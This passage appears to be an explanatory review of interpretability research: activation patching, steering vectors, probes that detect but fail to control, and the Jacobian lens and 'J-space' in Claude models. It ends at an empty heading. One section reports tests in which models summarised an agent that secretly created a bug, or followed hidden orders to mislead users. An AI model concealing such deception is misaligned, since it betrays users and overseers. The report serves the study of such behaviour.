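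Linear mappings are a reasonable default because later layers can easily read information that lies along a direction. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a nonlinear mapping. However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols nonlinearly, so the right restriction on the mapping may depend on the network and the task. Sutter and colleagues also favour linear mappings in their language-model experiments, but admit they cannot justify this formally.

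Knowing the circuit for indirect object identification helped Wang and colleagues predict a failure on new prompts. The circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name too, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the part about John giving something away. The share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

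Neither restriction rules out every misleading result. The dormant path in GPT-2 small and the inflated effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured both came from linear patches along a single direction. Testing on new inputs does not always reveal the problem either. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction in Llama-3.2-3B on prompts about cities and their languages. On all 100 test pairs, patching along that direction had a larger effect than patching the whole activation. Only the comparison with the full patch, which requires no training, showed that the effect was too large.

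## Why a direction that detects a concept may fail to steer it

Steering needs only a direction, which a trained linear probe already provides, while activation patching needs a second input to copy activations from. Pushing activations along the probe's direction often fails to change the behaviour that the probe detects, although it should work if the network relies on that direction.

### The steering procedure

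Suppose we want a model to express more trust in what it writes. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Record one layer's activations on texts that express trust and on neutral texts.
2. Compute a direction $v$ of length one from the recordings.
3. While the model generates text, add the direction to the residual stream at that layer, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, so that $h' = h + \alpha v$.
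4. Compare the result with unsteered text, and with text steered along random directions of the same length.

The usual choice in step 2 is the difference in means,

$$v = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_0}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_0 \rVert}$$

where $\mu_+$ is the average activation on the trusting texts and $\mu_0$ the average on the neutral ones. The main alternative is the weight vector of a linear probe, which can point in quite a different direction.

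Random directions are a necessary control because a strong enough push in any direction changes the text. Very strong pushes also break it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on pairs of conflicting instructions, such as one asking for JSON (a data format) and another for plain text. One setting had a raw success score of 0.276 even though 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops.

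### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derived what determines the effect of a small push. They measure a concept by the total probability $q$ of the next tokens that express it. For refusal, these might be "cannot" and "won't". Then $q = \sum_i r_i p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 if the token expresses the concept and 0 otherwise.

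If $J$ is the Jacobian from the activation to the logits, adding $v$ changes the logits by about $\delta = Jv$. The softmax then changes each token's probability by

$$\Delta p_i \approx p_i\,(\delta_i - \bar\delta), \qquad \bar\delta = \sum_j p_j \delta_j$$

A token therefore gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives a covariance across the vocabulary, in which each token counts in proportion to its probability:

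$$\Delta q \approx \sum_i r_i\, p_i\,(\delta_i - \bar\delta) = \mathrm{Cov}_p(r, Jv)$$

Every covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

$$\Delta q \approx \underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}} \cdot \underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}} \cdot \underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

Capacity measures how unevenly the push changes the logits. It is zero if all the logits rise equally, since an equal shift leaves the softmax output unchanged. Because $r$ contains only zeros and ones, responsiveness equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so it depends only on $q$, the concept's current probability. It peaks at 0.5 when $q$ is 0.5 and approaches zero when the concept is nearly impossible or nearly certain. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently the push raises the logits of the concept's tokens relative to the others.

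A concept with probability 0.3 has a responsiveness of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 0.458$. With a capacity of 0.2 and an alignment of 0.5, it gains about $0.2 \times 0.458 \times 0.5 \approx 0.046$. At a probability of 0.001, the responsiveness falls to 0.032 and the gain to about 0.003. If the alignment were −0.5, the concept would lose these amounts.

The example overstates the gain for the unlikely concept, because the three factors are not independent. A push that acts only on unlikely tokens also has little capacity. Suppose a push raises the logits of the concept's tokens by 0.2 and leaves all others unchanged. The alignment is then 1, but the capacity is $0.2\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so the gain is $0.2\,q(1-q)$, which is 0.042 at a probability of 0.3 and only 0.0002 at 0.001.

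### The three factors in real models

Shafran and Geva measured the factors at five depths in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They used 50 concepts, such as geographic locations and expressions of trust. GPT-4.1 mini wrote texts expressing each concept and neutral texts for comparison. A concept's tokens were those that occurred only in its own texts.

The square of the capacity is $v^\top G v$, where

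$$G = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J$$

The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $G$ give the output's sensitivity along a set of perpendicular axes. The effective number of sensitive axes is $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$. This is 4 if four eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, and close to 1 if one dominates. The median effective number was between 23 and 47, depending on the model, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. Difference-in-means directions had 90% more capacity than random directions, and probe directions had 38% more.

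The sensitive axes change with the context, and so does the best direction for promoting a concept. Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that would promote a concept most efficiently in each of several contexts. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. When a direction calculated for one context was used in another, it had less than a tenth of the best possible alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later ones.

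Even within one prompt, a direction's alignment depends on where it is added. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the last position has the highest capacity, but the difference-in-means direction for green has an alignment of only 0.14 there. Its alignment is 0.88 at the word "green", seven positions before the end. Adding the direction at "green" has 3.2 times the first-order effect on the probability of answering "green" as adding it at the last position.

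Responsiveness limits what steering can add to fluent text. As long as the steered text stayed fluent, 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens already in the top 2.5% of the vocabulary. This limit is fairly loose, since 2.5% of Gemma's vocabulary is about 6,400 tokens.

The main experiment steered the models on 16,000 web texts and compared cases in the top and bottom quarter for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect on the concept by 84%, and low responsiveness by 95%. With low alignment, steering towards a concept could suppress it. A low factor has to reduce the first-order effect, because that effect is defined as the product of the three factors. The experiment showed that the pattern also holds for pushes of realistic size, and that bottlenecks are common, with between 26% and 31% of the compared cases having exactly one low factor.

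### Causal probes

A probe may detect a concept along axes that have very little capacity. Shafran and Geva therefore averaged $G$ over the training texts for a concept, kept the 128 axes with the most capacity, and trained what they call a causal probe using only those axes. They then steered with both this probe and an ordinary one, and had a language model rate how clearly the generated text expressed the concept and how fluent it was.

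Causal probes improved the median steering score by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. They detected the concept with a median accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes, so the axes they left out had contributed little to detection. But causal probes often steered only about as well as the difference in means, which takes much less computation, so the simpler method may be enough for someone who only wants to steer.

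### Invented countries and code fences

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) compared a behaviour that is easy to steer with one that is not. For the difficult case, they asked Google's Gemma 2 2B questions about real and invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?". The model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated invented things from real ones with an AUROC of 1.000. One attention head also separated obscure real things from well-known ones with an AUROC of 0.993, so the model was probably not just reacting to strange names.

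Steering along the difference in means between invented and real made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. To get a direction that should produce refusals, the team subtracted the average unembedding vector of "The", "Yes", "is" and "It" from the average for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I". Its cosine similarity with the difference in means was −0.06, so the two directions were almost at right angles.

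The headline figure of 0.12 is the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and another detection direction. Galeone and colleagues built this detection direction from the unembedding vectors of typical first words, subtracting those of confident words ("The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo", "1") from those of cautious words ("I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It", "This"). The similarity ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models, and in Gemma 2 2B it was the same before and after instruction tuning. They interpret this consistency as a regularity that models acquire in pretraining.

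A simpler explanation is that the word lists overlap. "I" counts positively in both directions, "The" counts negatively in both, and "It" has opposite signs. If all token vectors were equally long and at right angles to one another, these overlaps alone would give

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{20} + \tfrac{1}{20} - \tfrac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{0.4}\,\sqrt{0.5}} \approx 0.11$$

in any model, whatever its training. Real token vectors are not exactly like this, but the calculation makes the 0.12 weak evidence about how models represent uncertainty. The −0.06 does not have this problem, and neither does the failure of the difference in means to produce refusals.

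Output format was the easy behaviour. When asked for JSON, Gemma 2 2B always wrapped it in code fences, the lines of three backticks that mark code. The team subtracted the fence's unembedding vector from that of the opening brace. Adding the resulting direction at layers 20 to 25 removed the fences from every answer, and all the answers were still correct. None of 100 random directions had this effect. The same direction also distinguished fenced from unfenced outputs, so it could both detect and control the behaviour.

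Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine between a detection direction and a control direction does not predict whether steering will work. For format, a detection direction computed from activations was also nearly at right angles to the direction that removed the fences. Llama 3.2 1B refused every question about invented things, although its cosine of 0.20 was nearly as low as Gemma's.

The decomposition helps to explain this. A cosine compares two vectors in activation space and ignores what the later layers do with them. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but they have the same effect if the later layers only add the two coordinates. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also warns against using the angle alone to judge how closely a probe's direction is related to one used for steering. Galeone and colleagues suggest asking instead whether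 the direction that controls a behaviour also detects it. The direction that controls format also detected it, but the refusal direction separated invented from real with an AUROC of only about 0.7. Two behaviours are too few to establish a general rule.

The team also tried to close the gap by rotating the word-based detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal. On new questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. The rotation may have had little to do with this, because the test compared the rotated direction only with no steering. In a smaller trial with 20 invented things, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees produced refusals 80% to 90% of the time.

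### Correcting medical errors

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether readings of a model's internal representations can be used to correct errors in clinical triage (deciding which patients need urgent help). They gave two models 400 short patient cases. A physician wrote 200 of them, and 132 of these contained a hazard. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and 12 of these contained a hazard. Three physicians agreed on the labels.

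Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1%. A linear probe on its layer 23 separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues call the difference a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions, and tried to close it with four interventions:

- Steerling-8B, the other model, routes its computation through 33,732 named concepts. The team overwrote the values of the 20 concepts most relevant to each type of hazard.
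- For Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They fixed the top 20 at their average strength on detected hazards, and also tried twice that strength.
- At layer 22 of Qwen, they added the average difference between the activations for detected and missed hazards. The study calls this activation patching, although it adds a direction and does not copy an activation.
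- At layer 23, they steered with the same kind of difference, which they call a truthfulness separator vector.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero (best of five settings) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features, hazard-related or random | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Layer 22 direction, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
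| Layer 22 direction, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Layer 23 direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Layer 23 direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The Steerling rows cover only the physician-written cases. Editing Steerling's hazard concepts worked no better than editing random ones. The layer 23 direction did better than chance at high strength. At strength 5 it corrected ten more hazards than it lost, while a random direction lost six more than it corrected. The team ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10. Even the best result left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected.

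The 53 points are the difference between two different measures, an AUROC of 0.982 and a sensitivity of 45%. Sensitivity, the share of hazards detected, depends on a threshold and AUROC does not, so a model with that AUROC can have a sensitivity of 45% just because its threshold is too strict. Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe was right on about 96% of the cases and Qwen on 70%.

Part of this remaining gap comes from how the team scored Qwen's answers. A program searched them for phrases such as "call your doctor" but missed third-person advice, such as to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A refined version of the program raised Qwen's measured sensitivity from 45.1% to 72.9%. Basu and colleagues argue that this flaw does not bias the comparison between steered and unsteered answers. But it also affected the steering directions, which they computed from the difference between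 detected and missed hazards. If the refined program still counts the original 65 detections, Qwen had detected about half of the 79 hazards scored as missed. The directions may then partly encode how Qwen phrases its advice, and some of the corrections may be changes in wording.

Another problem is that much of the probe's success may come from vocabulary and style. Hazards made up 66% of the physician's cases and 6% of the real messages, so the style of a text is a strong clue. A classifier that labelled every case from the physician as hazardous and every real message as harmless would be right 80% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.83. The probe already had an AUROC of 0.96 at layer 0, before the model could have done much reasoning. A text-only baseline would have shown how much of the probe's success came from vocabulary and style.

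The autoencoder was also not a fair test of steering with features. It had about 117 million weights but was trained on only 62,662 activations, all from the same 400 cases. On average, 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on each token, so it was hardly sparse. Basu and colleagues attribute the complete lack of effect to later layers compensating for the edit. That is possible, but replacing activations with an imperfect reconstruction usually disturbs a model at least a little. The verdicts would also have stayed the same if the edit was too weak or never reached the model.

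Other choices made steering look better than it was. The team tested the layer 22 and layer 23 directions on the same cases they had used to compute them. They also counted changes only among the hazard cases, so an edit that made Qwen recommend urgent care to everyone would have scored 79 corrections and no losses.

The study tested two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on one task. It is good evidence that these particular edits do not reliably repair triage errors, but it does not establish how much information Qwen represented internally about the hazards it missed.

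### Concepts that respond to steering

Steering can work very well when the goal is a particular next token. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, changed Gemma 2 2B's answers from London to Paris by steering at layer 22 of 26, so that the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same method had no effect at the middle layer, a common default.

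Billa tried to predict such differences by applying the logit lens to each layer and counting how often the correct answer was the top token. For 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the best layer's score predicted how far steering could raise the probability of the target answer, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering an answer about continents raised the target's probability by 0.77, while steering concepts related to odd and even numbers typically changed it by less than 0.01. A trained probe did not help in choosing the layer, because it was more than 93% accurate at every layer of the model, including early ones where steering had no effect.

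These correlations are partly due to concepts that score near zero on both measures. Without those concepts, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, though it stayed above 0.8 in the larger ones. The logit lens also captures only the direct route to the output through the unembedding. Billa steered refusals successfully from the middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B. He also cites work by Sofroniew and others in which directions for 171 emotion concepts affected the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

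In one of Billa's exceptions, steering towards "she" raised its probability by only 0.012, although the logit lens score was 0.50. Low capacity or poor alignment is a more likely cause than the one Billa gives, which is that "she" already had a probability of about 0.4 and so had little room to rise. Responsiveness is close to its maximum at 0.4.

The method of computing a direction can matter as much as the concept. *How Language Models Choose Sides* steered the choice between conflicting instructions. The difference in means separated the cases best, but steering with it reached a success score of only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. The average of four probes, each trained on a different conflict, reached 0.530, higher than any of the four alone. But in Shafran and Geva's experiments, the difference in means had more capacity than ordinary probes, so no single method seems to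 be best for every concept.

### Partial effects and null results

Some directions change behaviour in the intended way, but only slightly. In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) computed directions for two aspects of empathy in counselling replies, sharing the other person's feelings and showing understanding of their experience. Adding the direction for shared feelings in Qwen 2.5 7B raised a classifier's empathy score by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 2, which is 26% of the natural difference in score between the model's replies to emotional and neutral prompts. The corresponding figures were 8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 4% for Gemma 2 9B.

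Steering towards understanding had no measurable effect, but Jisun does not count this as a failure of steering because the classifier might have missed a real improvement. When given 16 pairs of replies that were equally warm but differed in how much understanding they showed, it could not reliably identify the reply that showed more.

*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) used a more sensitive measure, the number of Swiss francs that Gemma 3 4B chose to bet. People take different risks after a loss on paper than after one they have settled, and a direction at layer 18 separated the two situations on new prompts. Steering along this direction had no clear effect on the bets. The median bet stayed the same at every strength, and the mean rose slightly whether the push was towards "settled" or "on paper", whereas a direction that controlled risk-taking would raise it one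 way and lower it the other. Steering had a weak effect when the model was asked directly whether a gain or loss was settled. A similar direction raised the share of "settled" answers from 14% to 20%, and the opposite push lowered it to 12%.

Other failures may occur because a single direction can't produce the desired change. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether seven models would answer trivia questions correctly, then steered the models along the probes' directions. This corrected none of the wrong answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, which studies models that run the same layers several times, tried seven ways of turning a correctness signal into a direction or a small trained add-on. None consistently improved success on new questions, though the tests were small.

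Roy and colleagues used weak probes, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73, and added the direction at only one layer and one position. A more basic obstacle is that a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones in general does not specify which answer is right. Steering would have to make "Paris" more likely for one question and "1912" for another, and a single fixed direction can't be well aligned with every correct answer. At most, adding it could strengthen an answer that the model had already partly worked out. Refusal is a more realistic target, since the same few words work for every question.

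### Why steering works on some inputs and not others

A steering vector that has the intended effect on average can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on many inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) found that, for some concepts, spurious biases explained a substantial part of the variation in how well steering worked across inputs. Several vectors stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt. How well a behaviour could be steered depended mostly on the data set and less on the model.

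In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) looked for the cause in the training data. Braun steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions. Each set is about one trait, and each question has two possible answers, only one of which shows the trait. For question $i$, let $d_i$ be the activation with the trait's answer minus the activation with the other answer. The steering vector is the average of these differences over $n$ questions, $v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i$.

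Steering was more reliable for traits whose differences $d_i$ point in similar directions. Suppose the differences for one trait are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and those for another trait are (1, 2) and (1, −2). Both traits have the steering vector (1, 0). Its cosine similarity with each difference is 0.995 for the first trait and 0.45 for the second. For the second trait, the vector leaves out most of what changes on any given question.

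The other predictor of steering success was how well the steering vector itself separates activations with the trait from those without it. This is consistent with accurate probes failing to steer. A probe can be fitted to any direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, so almost every concept has a direction that detects it. Braun's measure is calculated only for the steering vector and compared across traits. Even good separation doesn't guarantee good steering, since the difference in means in *How Language Models Choose Sides* separated the cases best but steered poorly.

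*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared steering vectors trained on seven kinds of prompts and found that changing the prompts did not make steering reliable. All seven kinds had a positive effect on average, but the effect varied widely and was often the opposite of what was intended on individual inputs. The vectors frequently pointed in different directions, yet no kind of prompt was clearly better than the others.

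Braun concludes that a single straight direction is often too simple to approximate how a model represents a trait. Shafran and Geva's results suggest that later layers also respond differently to the same push in different contexts, which could make steering fail even if the representation were perfectly straight. If so, adapting the intervention to each context should help, and their results support this. At every step of generation, they predicted the effect of steering at each position and steered only the most promising quarter of positions. This raised the steering score by an average of 44% over steering a random quarter, and it helped in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer. Even then, the average scores for the four models were only 0.27 to 0.40 out of 1.

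## Reading an activation by its average effect on later outputs

Shafran and Geva found that the best direction for promoting a concept varies with context. The Jacobian lens averages over these differences to find what an activation tends to make a model output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

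### From a Jacobian to a list of words

The lens uses one matrix for each layer. Computing it takes three steps:

1. Run the model on a text of 128 tokens. For the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, compute the Jacobian to the final stream at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$.
2. Average these Jacobians over the positions in the text.
3. Average the results over a thousand texts that resemble the model's pretraining data.

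In symbols, the matrix is

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\,t,\,t' \geq t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's usual normalization and unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Every token in the vocabulary gets a score, and the readout is the list of highest-scoring tokens. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout at intermediate layers includes "spider", which appears neither in the prompt nor in the answer.

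Averaging separates a general disposition to say a word from an effect that depends on context. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the row of the Jacobian for the logit of "Rome" is (4, 2) in one context and (−4, 2) in another. The lens uses the average, which is (0, 2). The second coordinate contributes to the lens's output because it promotes "Rome" in both contexts. The first coordinate has a larger effect in each context but contributes nothing because its two effects cancel.

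The logit lens, which Venkatesh used to follow a count through the layers, does not use this matrix. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains that it gives the token the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. This works better near the output than in earlier layers, where the same information may lie along different directions. On a prompt with the answer "red", which requires identifying Mars first, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but word fragments below 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens, a map trained to match the model's final predictions, gave "red" from 38% of the depth onwards, so it did not show the step through Mars.

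The Jacobian lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which Gurnee and colleagues consider an advantage. It recovered known intermediate concepts more reliably than the other two on all six sets of prompts, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them.

### Swapping a concept partway through

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction for one token. To test whether the model uses "spider" to work out the number of legs, the researchers exchanged the activation's coordinates along the directions for "spider" and "ant". If $V$ is the matrix with these two directions as columns, the swap is

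$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$ and $\sigma$ exchanges the two numbers in $c$. If the coordinates are 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", they become 0.5 and 3. Everything at right angles to both directions stays the same. After this swap, Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8.

On 50 two-step questions of this kind, swapping the unspoken intermediate concept produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. This swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer itself, so the model seems to use the concept before it has worked out the answer. The timing makes it less likely that the swap works only because the direction for "ant" contains some of the direction for "6", in which case the swap would be weak evidence of reasoning.

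One swap can also change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. Across 16 kinds of questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap, especially small numbers. The model may handle these concepts elsewhere or represent them along directions that the lens does not find.

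### The J-space and everything outside it

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a combination of enough token directions can produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that a few token directions can produce without negative weights:

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \geq 0, \quad |S| \leq k$$

They usually allow up to 25 directions, because adding more token directions typically improves the fit no more than adding random ones. The J-space part of an activation never explains more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explain.

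A small part can still matter, as the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' networks did. The researchers computed directions for concepts by averaging activations, without using the lens. They split each direction into its J-space part and the remainder, then swapped concepts along each part to measure how much it mattered. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, and in the other it had to answer two-step questions.

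| Direction used for the swap | New item among the five likeliest outputs | New answer to a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions for the tokens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's direction | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 0% | 6% |

The naming experiment overstates how much the J-space part normally contributes, because the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size. This part had 6–7% of the variance, so it is normally only about a quarter as long as the whole direction. Its effect on what the model names is also unsurprising, because the J-space directions were chosen for their effect on words. The last row is better evidence that the J-space matters, because the remainder lost most of its effect once it could no longer change the J-space in later layers.

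But a word can appear in the readout without influencing the model's current task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

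Some information enters the J-space only when the task requires it. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text with line breaks at the right width without any numbers appearing in the readout. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the readout. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke lines.

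Other readouts look like objections that the model never writes down. The researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin an answer with an option it had previously rejected, on questions such as whether to put animal welfare above cheap food. "BUT" then appeared strongly in the readout, yet the model went on to argue for the option in 88% of cases.

The weights partly explain why one direction can affect so many answers. In the middle layers, the MLPs amplified token directions up to about ten times as much as random directions. Some attention heads also specialize in copying token directions between positions. Gurnee and colleagues tested these heads by adding a token direction while the model read a question about whether someone had implanted a thought in it. With all heads intact, the model named the added concept up to 54% of the time. Removing the 1% of heads that were best at copying token directions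 lowered this to 9%, but changed the model's top prediction at only 5% of positions in ordinary text.

### What survives without the J-space

In a broader test, the researchers suppressed most of the J-space. At every position in a range of layers, they removed the activation's component along each of the ten most active token directions. They left out directions for the ten most likely next tokens so that the edit would not simply block the answer.

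With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Scores hardly changed on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification, judging grammar and extracting answers from a passage. Performance on translation, summarization, analogies, sonnets and trivia questions fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning, perhaps because the text then held the intermediate results.

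Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) lists recalling simple facts as something that does not involve the J-space. That fits the multiple-choice results but not the trivia results. Most of the tasks on which the model still did well require choosing or copying an answer, while many of those on which it did worse require writing one. Part of the decline may therefore come from removing words the model was about to write a few tokens later. This is less likely to explain the collapse on two-step questions, which have very short answers.

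Gurnee and colleagues describe the surviving tasks as automatic and the others as flexible. They also suggest that "automatic" could be defined as independent of the J-space, but then the claim that automatic tasks do not need the J-space would be true by definition. They acknowledge that they cannot yet predict which group a new task belongs to.

### Training what a model would say if interrupted

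If a model reasons with representations of things it could say, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts in that situation. Counterfactual reflection training tests this prediction. The researchers had Haiku 4.5 work on ten thousand tasks and stopped it partway through each one. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", along with principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document about how its models should behave. After Haiku replied, they fine-tuned it to produce the same reply without the principles.

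Training rewarded only the words of the reflection, not the actions before it, and the tests contained no reflection question. In 27 test cases, Haiku had to summarize the progress of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one. In another 100, the instructions for a professional role contained a hidden order to mislead the user. A language model scored the answers from 0 for disclosing the deception to 1 for carrying it out.

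| Test | Original model | After training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Invented bug, ethics words removed | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Hidden order | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Hidden order, ethics words removed | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the readouts before Haiku wrote anything. Removing the directions for these words nearly erased the improvement on the invented bugs without affecting the original model, which is good evidence that the improvement depended on those directions. In the test with hidden orders, removing them made both models more deceptive, but about three quarters of the gap between the models remained, so most of that improvement must come from something else. Fine-tuning on thousands of paragraphs about honesty might make a model more honest regardless of where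 the paragraphs appear.

### Objections and better lenses

The lens can name only concepts that are single tokens. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a person has to connect the two. A list such as "spider", "legs", "eight" also doesn't show how the concepts relate. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* points out that the lens finds variables but reveals little about how the model computes them.

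Readouts are also noisy in roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these layers lack such concepts or the lens fails to find them. The post *R-Lens* suggests that the lens is at least partly responsible. Its method changes how the derivatives are computed so that errors spread less. This makes readouts in early layers clearer and reveals some concepts that the original lens misses.

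In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey combined this change with another improvement in their J++ lens (*Circuits Updates*). The lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. It also filters out spurious tokens. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the Jacobian lens or the R-lens. It still uses one matrix per layer for every context, and its output is a list of tokens, which cannot show how concepts relate.

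It is less clear how well the lens works in other models. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model. But the post *J-Lens* reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. A shortage of data is probably not the reason, since using more data did not change the result, and in Sonnet 4.5 ten texts were enough for the Jacobian lens to outperform the logit lens. Such small, old models may lack the structure that the lens finds in larger ones.

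Another objection is to the comparison with the brain. In global workspace theory, people become conscious of information when it enters a small shared workspace that many specialized brain processes can read. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of the theory, call the J-space a landmark finding but list several differences between it and the brain's workspace. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) note that loops sustain the brain's workspace, while a transformer's forward pass has no loops. They also consider 25 concepts a lot, since most estimates of human working memory capacity are three or four.

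The number of separate ideas is probably much smaller than 25. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the readouts at once, and one or two at any layer. Dehaene and Naccache also asked for evidence that information enters the J-space all at once, as their theory predicts. Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two countries in varying proportions and found that activations in early layers changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the model's depth, activations jumped from one country to the other at a threshold. This pattern also appeared without using the lens, so the boundary at that depth is probably not just an artefact of the method.

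The neuroscientists also proposed a test that bears more directly on behaviour. The model read a passage that implied a country, such as France, and was told either to name that country or to name a different one. Removing the implied country's direction from early J-space layers barely affected the model's ability to name the country when told to, but made it fail to avoid the country about five times as often. Removing the direction from late layers made the model less likely to name the country under either instruction. The same word can therefore play different roles at different depths.

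### Describing an activation in sentences

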